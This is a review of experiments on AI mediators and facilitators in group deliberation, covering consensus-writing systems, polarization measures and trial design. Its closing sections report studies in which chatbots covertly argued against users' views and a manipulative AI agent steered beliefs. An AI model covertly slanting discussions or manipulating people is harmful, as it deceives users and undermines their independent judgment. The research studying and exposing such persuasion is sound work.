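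Without random selection, the imbalance can be much greater. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) describe a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and were already committed to environmental action. Such an assembly can follow all the usual steps and still be a like-minded group.

Organizers probably can't prevent polarization by screening out the people most prone to it. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) re-examined the immigration experiment's participants. Those whose opinions became more extreme and those whose opinions moderated did not differ in social background or in cognitive or emotional profile.

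It is also unclear how long the changes last. In the immigration experiment, most of the average shifts remained three weeks later, but the researchers did not survey the control group again then. According to PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, participants in America in One Room moderated their views in the short run but eventually returned to their old ones, although their greater civic engagement lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, likewise found that a year later the participants voted differently from the control group, which they attribute to increased political engagement.

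Participants' return to their old views does not show that the opinions they formed over the weekend were mistaken. They went home to their usual news and company, which may have led them to abandon conclusions they had good reasons for. But if a developer used such a poll to decide how an AI system should behave, the system might reflect opinions that many participants no longer held a year later.

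### Automated moderators

Deliberative Polls are difficult to run for large numbers of people. Tessler and colleagues relate this to what Fishkin calls a trilemma, the difficulty of combining political equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion. Moderators are part of the cost, and Stanford's online deliberation platform replaces them with software that manages the queue of speakers in a video meeting, limits the length of each turn and prompts people who have said little. Unlike an AI facilitator, the software can do this without a language model.

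Goyal and colleagues analyzed large online polls of this kind. They found signs that people changed their opinions by selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, although different measures of argument quality were related to opinion change in different ways. This fits Fishkin's view that participants weigh the merits. But weighing the merits might not protect a like-minded group from polarization, since most of the well-reasoned arguments its members voice may be on one side.

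Comparing participants with a control group tests the whole event, so it can't isolate the effect of the automated moderator. To isolate that effect, researchers could repeat the language experiment with like-minded groups, giving some a human moderator, some an automated one and some none.

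## Experiments with AI that writes consensus statements

An AI mediator has more influence over the content of a discussion than software that manages a queue of speakers, because it writes the statement that participants accept or reject. The main evidence about such mediators comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which reports tests of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers ran the experiments in 2023 and built the system on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its prose is a poor guide to what current models could write. The results remain useful because the researchers also recorded how participants' own opinions changed.

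### From private opinions to a joint statement

In the main experiments, groups of up to five people considered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to one another. For each question, the procedure went as follows:

1. Each member had five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements for the group from these opinions. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
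3. A second, smaller model predicted how each member would rank the 16 candidates, given what that member had written.
4. The system held a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots and kept the winner. It repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members read the winning statements and ranked them, and a real election picked one.
6. Each member wrote a private critique of that statement.
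7. The system drafted revised statements in the same way, now using the critiques as well, and the members ranked those.
8. The members chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

They also rated their own position on each question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" on a seven-point scale, before the first question and again after the last.

The second model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It gives every statement a score for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely she is to prefer one statement to the other:

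P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the model expects her to prefer A 73 percent of the time.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote wins, and near-identical statements do not split the vote. A majority could gain influence over the text at this step, because a statement that three of five members prefer to all the others wins no matter how much the other two dislike it. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed its statements.

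To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to write statements for the other five. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but they still won more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of raters found them clearer and more informative, but found no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or were polarizing.

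Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People may like a text better after working on it, so the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then compare statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. The groups ranked the statements higher when they used the critiques.

### What the agreement index measures

To see whether opinions moved as well, Tessler and colleagues used the position ratings to calculate a *group agreement index*:

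agreement = 100 × |members who agree − members who disagree| / all members

A group scores 60 when four members agree and one disagrees. The score rises to 80 if the dissenter becomes neutral and to 100 if she agrees.

The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts, which together had 1,692 participants. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the index by 40 points, so a rise of about 8 points would result if one person joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

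The researchers accurately describe this as groups becoming less divided. The result does not show whether the groups polarized, because the index depends only on which side of neutral people are on, not on how far they are from it. The group of five used earlier to illustrate the formulas, whose members start at 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6, has an index of 60. The table shows what the index would be after each of the five outcomes considered in that example.

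| Where the five end | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Index | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | polarized and converged |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | converged only |
| 4, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80 | polarized only |
| 2, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 | spread out, no polarization |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100 | reversed |

The index rises from 60 to 100 in both of the first two outcomes, although the group's average rises in one and doesn't change in the other. The index also rises to 100 if the group completely reverses its view.

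The index is least useful for the groups that are, in theory, most likely to drift. A group whose members all start at 5 already scores 100, and it would still score 100 if they all moved to 7. More than a fifth of the groups in the first cohort were unanimous at the start, so their scores could not rise, however extreme they became.

### Movement toward the majority

About 77 percent of discussions began with some disagreement, so the researchers could track whether people moved toward the majority or the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, depending on the cohort, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

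The pull toward the majority was probably stronger than those fairly even percentages suggest. A majority has more members to lose, so careless answers would tend to favor the minority. Suppose four people agree, one disagrees, and each has a 10 percent chance of switching sides through a careless answer. The majority would then grow about 7 percent of the time and the minority about 31 percent.

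Position ratings also moved toward the majority's side. This is the result closest to group polarization, but the majorities grew, so at least part of the movement was majority shift. The published averages do not show whether supporters also became more extreme.

Participants' reports suggest that many accepted the group's wording without feeling they had changed their minds. They reported no change of view in 60 percent of cases and said they had moved closer to the group in 30 percent. Yet in 67 percent of cases they chose the group's final statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view.

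The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their final ratings depended on the others' initial positions. Tessler and colleagues infer that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who has adopted the group's view for another reason will probably like a statement of it.

### Reading the others' opinions

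Participants learned something about what the others thought from reading the statements, and that information alone might have changed their views. To check, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. The agreement index changed by −0.5 points (standard error 1), so even a rise of 3 points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

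The mediated procedure therefore increased agreement more than reading a few paragraphs did. The statement itself may not have been the cause, because the people who only read opinions also skipped the critique. The critique gave participants in the main experiments a second chance to write about the question, and Brauer and colleagues found that stating a view repeatedly can change it. An exploratory analysis makes this explanation less likely, because views also converged in discussions where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and those had no critique stage. However, the analysis selected discussions where the human mediator did well, and agreement may have been easier to reach in those. If the result holds up, it suggests that joint statements promote convergence whether a person or a machine writes them.

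The comparison is consistent with the older finding that people shift when they learn others' positions. The older experiments measured how far opinions moved, whereas the agreement index would not have changed if a like-minded group had become more extreme after reading one another's paragraphs.

### Checks on the statements

The researchers tested whether the movement toward the majority could be explained by the machine simply writing down the majority's view. They converted each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They did the same with a sentence that agreed with the proposal and one that disagreed, then measured where every text fell along the line between those two. This let them estimate how much weight a group statement gave to minority opinions.

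On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority. The initial statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 percent, and the revised statements gave them 36 percent. Almost all statements (96 percent) fell within the range of the group's own opinions. The initial statements seem to have favored the majority only in proportion to its size, and critiques from the minority then seem to have moved the revised statements toward the minority's views.

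On this measure, selecting statements did not produce the choice shift that simple majority voting would. The text moved slightly toward the minority while people's ratings moved toward the majority, which averaging can't easily explain. If the five members at 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6 all moved halfway toward a statement at their mean of 5, they would end at 4, 5, 5, 5.5 and 5.5, closer together but with the same mean. A statement that gave the dissenter extra weight would lower that mean. For ratings to move toward the majority, people in the minority must have moved a larger share of the way toward the statement than the others did, or the statements must have contained arguments that the measure didn't capture.

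The second possibility is plausible because the measure is rough. The scores for participants' written opinions explained only 41 percent of the variation in their ratings. A statement can also take a position that gives both sides their due weight but still present the majority's case more persuasively.

The researchers also tested whether groups moved further toward the majority view when they saw more statements supporting it. They found no relationship, and concluded that the contents of the statements, not mere exposure to majority views, caused the movement. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because ruling out one cause does not establish another, and the second survey might have shown some movement for unrelated reasons.

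### A virtual citizens' assembly

In the spring of 2023, the researchers recruited 200 people representative of the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Unlike a full citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding. Every group considered the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

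They found some evidence of this for five questions.

| Position | Percentage agreeing, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60 | 75 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39 | 51 |
| Encourage national pride | 42 | 57 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77 | 85 |
| Reach net zero | 75 | 80 |

The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. With nine independent questions and the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one would appear to show a shift even if no views had really changed. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 percent, but that could easily be chance.

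On prisons, the minimum wage and net zero, the majority view gained support, which is the usual pattern. On asylum and national pride, fewer than half of the participants agreed at first and more than half did afterward, which looks less like the amplification of an existing lean. Better arguments on one side, or a wish to appear generous, may have pulled the groups the same way wherever they started. The model's own leanings could also have done this, since the same system wrote the statements for every group.

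To test for slant in the system, the researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side moved more toward agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (estimate 0.11, standard error 0.07). They take this as evidence against a bias in the language model. But the test relies on differences between groups, so it could miss a bias that pushed all of them equally hard toward the same position.

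The directions of the shifts provide only weak evidence. Four of the five were toward positions that British politics associates with the left, but the fifth was toward national pride, which usually isn't. People can also move in a common direction without AI. In the Finnish immigration experiment, both sides did so relative to the control group. The virtual assembly had no control group that answered the nine questions twice, so its results can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of thinking about the questions for an hour.

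A slant too small to detect in 200 people could still matter if a single AI mediator served a whole country. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a feedback loop in which one biased model edits messages between many people, and the bias grows as they form opinions from the edited messages.

### Like-minded groups and live discussion

None of the experiments deliberately grouped like-minded people. The researchers chose questions that might divide people, and most groups were divided. Minority views gained weight after the critiques, but this result depends on the group having a minority to write critiques. In a like-minded group, the critiques would come from people on the same side, and some might object that the statement was too timid.

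The system would not by itself correct for a one-sided pool of arguments. Tessler and colleagues note that it cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to ill-informed statements. They recommend using it within a larger process that recruits a balanced set of participants. The published results do not test the prediction that even a faithful summary of a one-sided pool makes a like-minded group more extreme.

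DeepMind's public data may already contain part of the answer. Researchers could check whether ratings moved from "somewhat agree" toward "strongly agree" in discussions where all five members began on the same side. These groups agreed by chance, so they would probably lack the shared identity of a party or a church. Still, the analysis would take little effort and could show whether a new experiment with like-minded groups is urgent.

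The experiments also lacked a comparison with live discussion. People who read one another's opinions could not reply to them, ask a question or hear an objection answered. The finding that AI mediation increased agreement and reading did not is therefore no evidence that a mediator does better, or worse, than a conversation. Other researchers have since come closer to such a comparison, though on different tasks:

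- *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment with a human mediator, an AI mediator or none in a live text dispute. The dispute was between a human seller and a buyer played by an AI, so there was no group whose views could polarize.
- Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, reports on 391 small-group discussions among 1,173 Americans. Some participants first talked privately with a chatbot that helped them think through their own views. Their groups went on to have better discussions, by a standard index of deliberative quality, than groups without the chatbot. The benefit was largest where members disagreed, so it may be smaller for like-minded groups.
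- *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 one-to-one conversations between a person and a language model with earlier deliberative polls. On questions from America in One Room, people's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but there was no sign that the conversations with a model did.

The last result suggests that conversation with an AI is not enough by itself to moderate opinions. Participants may also need to encounter other people's views, as they do in a live group and, less directly, in a Habermas Machine statement. The evidence for this is thin because the partisan comparison was not part of the original analysis plan and the studies took place in different countries with different measures.

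### Proposals for larger groups

DeepMind's experiments had at most five people per group, a size at which human mediators can still compete. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest scaling up by dividing, for example, a thousand residents among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of the common ground at each table, merge the statements from ten tables at a time, and then merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions.

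This arrangement could amplify the majority's view, like the stacked panels in the earlier arithmetic on majority rule. Minority views would become weaker at each level if the tables passed on only what most of their members could accept, but not if every table's statement passed on those views in proportion. The existing experiments had a single level, so they do not show which would happen.

Tessler and colleagues mention other risks that could affect drift. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, which would give their votes too little weight in the simulated election. As one remedy, Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predictions made about them and letting them correct errors. Participants might also learn to exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement toward themselves. In a like-minded group, this would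 make the written opinions more extreme than the private ones before the machine wrote anything.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time participants need to read, write and return as a discussion develops. In that system, an AI representative deliberates on each user's behalf. This requires less of people's attention, but the users have not heard one another's reasons, even if their representatives agree.

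### Is agreement the right goal?

Philosophers and political theorists have objected to the aim of the Habermas Machine as well as to its methods. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its designers misread Habermas. On his reading, Habermas thinks that a real argument requires people to be open to agreeing with one another, but not that agreement is the purpose of the argument or the test of its success. Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" and holds that any result must remain open to challenge. A machine built to produce agreement has failed if people discover that their positions are irreconcilable, even though that could be worthwhile for a group to learn.

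Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with one another. They write and rate texts alone, so he says that any change of mind comes from a proposal that an algorithm predicts they will accept, not from exchanging reasons with their peers. He adds that a language model generated the questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. He concedes that this last point applies more to the experiments than to the machine, which could work just as well on questions that participants chose.

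Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with an automatic consensus generator: the kind of agreement it produces, whom it includes morally, and the idea of rationality behind it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life rather than automate them. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) makes the broader charge stated in its title.

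The machine's designers anticipated some of this. The 2024 paper discusses whether agreement is desirable and says that a group statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. People may endorse the statement as the outcome of a fair process while still disagreeing about the issue. The 2026 paper develops this position and defines "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement might say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. It also says that AI should not force opinions together, and that its statements are proposals for people to accept or reject.

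The researchers accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy that people build face to face, but participants may be more candid because nobody else in the group can judge them for what they write. Two findings are some evidence against the idea that the machine imposed agreement. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, though they may not have noticed all the influence on them. More than 60 percent of groups in the first cohort were also still not unanimous at the end.

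If the goal is a fair account of where people agree and disagree, the process can succeed without changing anyone's private opinion. The rise in the agreement index would then be a side effect, and the movement toward the majority would need an explanation before anyone counted it as a benefit. The training also fits this goal imperfectly, because the system learned to choose statements that people would rank highly, and people may rank an honest report of a deep disagreement below a vaguer statement that everyone can accept. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from much larger groups could lead to short, bland statements.

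*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes changes that respond to the critics. The system would score a draft on how well it covers minority views and criticisms as well as on expected endorsement. It would also trace every clause to the contributions behind it, partly by rewriting the statement without a given contribution and seeing what changed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and people from underrepresented groups would get more challenges per round. Nothing would become final until people had ratified it. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for others to test. Tracing would help people see whether a statement reflected what they wrote, but it might not reveal arguments that nobody in a like-minded group had made.

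## Experiments with AI facilitators in live discussion

An AI facilitator can raise an argument that nobody in the group has made, while people are still talking and can answer it. A mediator that works only from members' written opinions can't do this. Adding arguments also carries a risk, because it can influence the outcome of the discussion. Most experiments with AI facilitators measured something other than group polarization, such as how much information people shared. The most direct test of whether a facilitator increases or reduces polarization involved 16 people.

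### Common ground or missing perspectives

In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two AI facilitators in discussions of Dutch climate policy. They put students from a master's course in four groups of four. Each group held two online chats, each with a different facilitator. One chat was about requiring homeowners to improve the energy performance of their buildings, and the other was about expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. The students talked for two and a half minutes, then the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted a message. After five of these rounds, they stated their position on the policy again.

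Both facilitators used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4, and the same collection of documents with evidence for and against the policies. The "supportive" AI summarized what the group agreed on, noted the remaining disagreements and suggested a compromise. The "deliberative" AI presented objections from personas whose perspectives were missing from the discussion. Xia and colleagues had created the personas by sorting more than 12,000 responses to a national climate survey into clusters and using a language model to write a persona for each cluster. After every round, the AI chose one of the missing personas, worked out what that person would object to, and looked up evidence for the objections. It then posted a short profile of the persona along with the counterarguments.

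With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The clearest case was a group where three of the four members initially opposed the policy. With the deliberative AI, most groups moved toward the middle. Fewer students shifted in their group's initial direction and more stayed where they were, but the number who moved the opposite way did not clearly differ. The deliberative AI may therefore have worked mainly by keeping students from following their group, rather than by persuading them to take the other side.

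This is roughly what theories of group polarization predict for a summary of common ground and for counterarguments from outside. The students also rated how much each AI helped bring in arguments and reduce the pressure to conform. The deliberative AI averaged 5.17 for bringing in arguments, and the supportive AI averaged 3.98. Their averages for reducing the pressure to conform were closer, at 4.50 and 3.86. Xia and colleagues suggest that a persona has less social influence because it lacks the presence of a real group member. However, the ratings are only impressions, and students who preferred one session may have rated everything about it higher.

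Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive, and chance could easily have produced them. If each group were equally likely to become more extreme or more moderate, at least two of four would become more extreme 69 percent of the time, and at least three of four would become more moderate 31 percent of the time. Each group also discussed a different policy with each AI, so any difference between its two results could be due to the topic rather than the facilitator.

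No group talked without an AI, so the results don't show whether the supportive AI made two groups more extreme or only failed to stop a drift that would have happened anyway. In the group with three opponents, some of the shift may have been majority shift, if the fourth member moved toward the other three.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers repeat the comparison with separate groups for each facilitator, and expect the two to differ by 0.4 standard deviations in how far they move opinions. They want 80 percent power, which means that if the difference is real, the trial should detect it four times out of five at the usual 5 percent threshold. If all the participants were independent of one another, each arm of the trial would need

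2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 98 people

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that threshold and that power. But people who have just talked to one another tend to end up with similar views, so four members of one group tell researchers less than four strangers would. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, the number of people has to rise by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9

which brings it to 186 people, or 47 groups of four, in each arm. The two arms together need 94 groups and 376 people. A third arm without any AI, which the comparison badly needs, brings the total to 141 groups and 564 people.

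The assumptions matter a good deal, as the number of groups per arm shows:

| Difference to detect | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 128 | 187 | 246 |
| 0.4 SD | 32 | 47 | 62 |
| 0.6 SD | 15 | 21 | 28 |

A trial in which every group works with both facilitators, as in the Dutch experiment, can be smaller because each group is compared with itself. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for such paired designs. At the same threshold and power, the formula gives 50 groups if the effect size of 0.4 is measured in standard deviations of the difference between a group's two sessions. With only four groups, either design could reliably detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a short chat.

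Trials of the necessary size are feasible. Revel recruited enough people to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations in the experiment on reflecting with a chatbot before a discussion. Like-minded groups may not be hard to find either. In that experiment, 53 percent of the three-person groups that discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting had no members with opposing views, compared with 17 percent of those that discussed police use of live facial recognition. AI facilitators will therefore often work with like-minded groups even when nobody set out to form them, though this will happen more on some topics than on others.

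### Putting new arguments into the pool

There is better evidence that an AI can broaden what people talk about. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had already compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. Two, five and eight minutes into the chat, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and a bot posted a randomly chosen missing argument with the words "Have you considered".

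A bot that picks at random from the arguments a group hasn't raised tends to correct an imbalance, even if it has no data on which way the group leans. Suppose the list holds 20 arguments on each side, and a group has raised 12 in favor and 3 against. Of the 25 arguments left, 17 are against, so the bot will post an opposing one 68 percent of the time. But the correction depends on the list. If it held 30 arguments in favor and 10 against, the bot would add to this group's lean most of the time.

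In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the averages were between 16.2 and 17.4 with the bot and 15.4 without. These increases are smaller than the three arguments the bot supplied, so participants may have taken up some of its suggestions without thinking of any others. The bot did not make participation more equal, and in the second experiment participants felt that discussions with the bot represented different perspectives less well. Vuk and colleagues did not set out to test whether opinions became more or less extreme. On the persuasive-arguments account, a broader pool of arguments should reduce polarization in a like-minded group, but one or two extra arguments out of sixteen might not reduce it by much.

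Fulay and Roy tried a more personal form of the same idea at the student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed half an hour of small-group discussion and generated profiles of three people whom the assembly's plans might affect, often a small local business owner or a university maintenance worker. The students picked a profile and read out that person's objections. They could also have the tool write a question from that person's point of view for a panel of experts. The tool had some influence on their work, since several groups asked the panel what the policies would cost small businesses.

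Most of the students found the exercise useful, and their reported empathy for people with other views on sustainability rose from 5.5 before the assembly to 6.1 after the session. Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool, because the students had also spent the day in other discussions and there was no comparison group. The researchers asked about empathy and understanding, not about positions on the policies. A group could become more sympathetic to its critics while its views moved further from theirs. In the English immigration experiment, mixed groups similarly grew warmer toward the other party without moderating their views.

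One student worried that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting different people. That worry would apply even if the personas were accurate, because an organizer who can simulate a small-business owner has less reason to invite a real one.

The persona tool was introduced after the first round of discussion, whereas the deliberative AI in the Dutch experiment intervened throughout. Objections might help more if raised earlier, since people may be reluctant to abandon a position they have stated in front of others. None of these experiments varied when the AI intervened.

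### Better information sharing is not less drift

Two larger trials tested AI facilitators on tasks with a correct answer. Both used a *hidden profile*, a puzzle in which each group member receives only some of the facts and the best option becomes clear only when the members pool what they know. Groups usually do badly because they spend their time on facts everybody already has.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In some groups, an AI facilitator asked quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI and 39 percent of those without. But only 23 percent of the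 groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 63 percent of the groups with the AI, members mentioned enough facts for a simple count of advantages and drawbacks to favor the best city. But the researchers had distributed the facts so that every member began with a slight preference for the same inferior city, which made the groups like-minded in effect. Facts about that city were also more strongly associated with a group's choice than facts about the other cities. The shared initial preference mostly persisted even though more information entered the discussion.

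*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 138 groups of three choosing among candidates for a faculty job. All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator and in 26 of 46 groups with one. Whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately made no difference to accuracy. The AI did not know the candidates' ratings. After each message it judged whether a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a devil's-advocate objection would help most, and it was more likely to object when the group had agreed quickly.

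This facilitator may have succeeded where the earlier one did not because of the devil's advocate, the newer language model, or the way the researchers distributed the facts. In the job task, each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with mixed views. If that initial disagreement explains the result, the two trials suggest that an AI facilitator helps people who disagree sort out the facts but does less for groups that already agree, which are the ones at risk of polarization.

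Neither trial shows what would happen on a question of values. In the job experiment, groups with an AI facilitator exchanged nearly 60 percent more messages of agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. This is an improvement when there is a best candidate and the group has found the evidence, but when there is no best answer, the same push toward agreement could lead a dissenter to conform without anyone learning anything. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help on such questions.

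Sharing arguments more fully can even increase polarization. In the earlier example of three people with three arguments each, a facilitator that drew out every argument would make the group more extreme, and the arguments would justify that shift. It would also prevent the further, unjustified shift that happens when people keep opposing arguments to themselves. Researchers who recorded only positions would count the justified shift against the facilitator and, without a comparison group, would miss the shift it prevented.

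### A facilitator that favors one side

The usual measure of group polarization can miss the effect of a slanted AI facilitator, which moves all groups in the same direction rather than moving opposing groups further apart. Suppose half of the groups in a trial lean toward a proposal and half lean against it, and discussion alone would move each group 0.5 points in its own direction. If the AI's slant adds 0.3 points in favor everywhere, the supporters move by +0.8 and the opponents by −0.2. The measure counts movement in a group's own direction as positive, so these shifts become 0.8 and 0.2, and their average is still 0.5. The slant appears only in the plain average of the shifts, which is +0.3 instead of zero. Recruiting more groups would reduce chance error but not this error.

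Parisi and colleagues found signs of such a slant in two experiments with 879 people. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide a budget among three charities, and their choices determined how the researchers split a real donation of $7,200. Each person privately proposed a division before and after the discussion. Groups whose members agreed more had more weight in the final split, which gave everyone a reason to seek consensus. AI facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed what people agreed on, shifting some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, and with nine charities and several versions of the facilitator, a few differences would appear by chance. The experiments need to be repeated before the size of the effect can be treated as settled.

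Participants' reactions were not a reliable check on this influence. They preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator changed the results. They liked it mainly because they felt it made the discussion more inclusive, though participation was as unequal as before. An organizer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed both the influence and the unequal participation.

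Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI and humans, including championship debaters, could move people by arguing for one side in one-to-one conversations about British policy. A conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI moved people's agreement by roughly 14 points on a 100-point scale. The debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses, moved it by about 8.

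The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the different kinds of persuader, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Similarly, Hinsz and Davis had earlier found that the number of arguments matters as well as their quality.

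In the experiment with the fictional cities, the AI facilitator's messages averaged 79 words and the human facilitators' averaged 9, and the AI contributed roughly seven times as much text. Its task was only to organize the discussion. If a system that wrote this much also favored a side, it could skew the mix of arguments in a small group through volume alone. Limiting the length and frequency of its messages would be a simple precaution, and participants who found the AI distracting might also welcome it.

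A slanted AI could also produce something that looks like group polarization. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI that argued for it, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to various kinds of human persuader. In a group with a single opponent, an AI that argued for the majority's side might well shift the group toward that side by winning the opponent over.

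But these conversations were one-to-one, so they are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in a group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message from the same model. A facilitator that posts to a whole group every few minutes, and seldom replies to anyone's particular doubts, falls somewhere between a conversation and a single message. Other members of the group can also contradict it.

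The large effects come from models instructed to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model influenced people much more when it was instructed to argue for a side. When it only provided information, its political lean had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. This is reassuring about accidental slant in ordinary conversations, but it is in some tension with the charity experiments, where the researchers had not set out to favor any charity. People may have had weaker views about the charities than about politics, or a facilitator may influence a decision by selecting what to summarize, even without arguing for anything.

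### Open and covert persuasion

A facilitator might argue openly for a position, as the deliberative AI did when it presented a persona with objections, or it might appear neutral while favoring one side. The best evidence on long-term covert influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). For eight weeks, some of the study's 3,160 participants used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. These effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

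Covert slant in a facilitator could still be harmful. The covert chatbot had to wait for its users to mention the policy, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. Velez and colleagues stress that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. In an organized deliberation, though, the organizer has already brought everyone together to discuss the policy, and the AI can address it in every message. A covertly slanted facilitator would hide its slant, as the eight-week chatbot did, and also get the attention that people gave to the open conversation.

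*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) suggests that concealment helps a persuader once the conversation is on the topic. People who talked to a manipulative AI agent moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the belief it was promoting. When the interface pointed out the agent's tactics as it used them, the shift was 3.3 points. The same kind of display could work for an AI facilitator, for example by marking which side each of its arguments supports and keeping a running count. Nobody seems to have tried this in a group.

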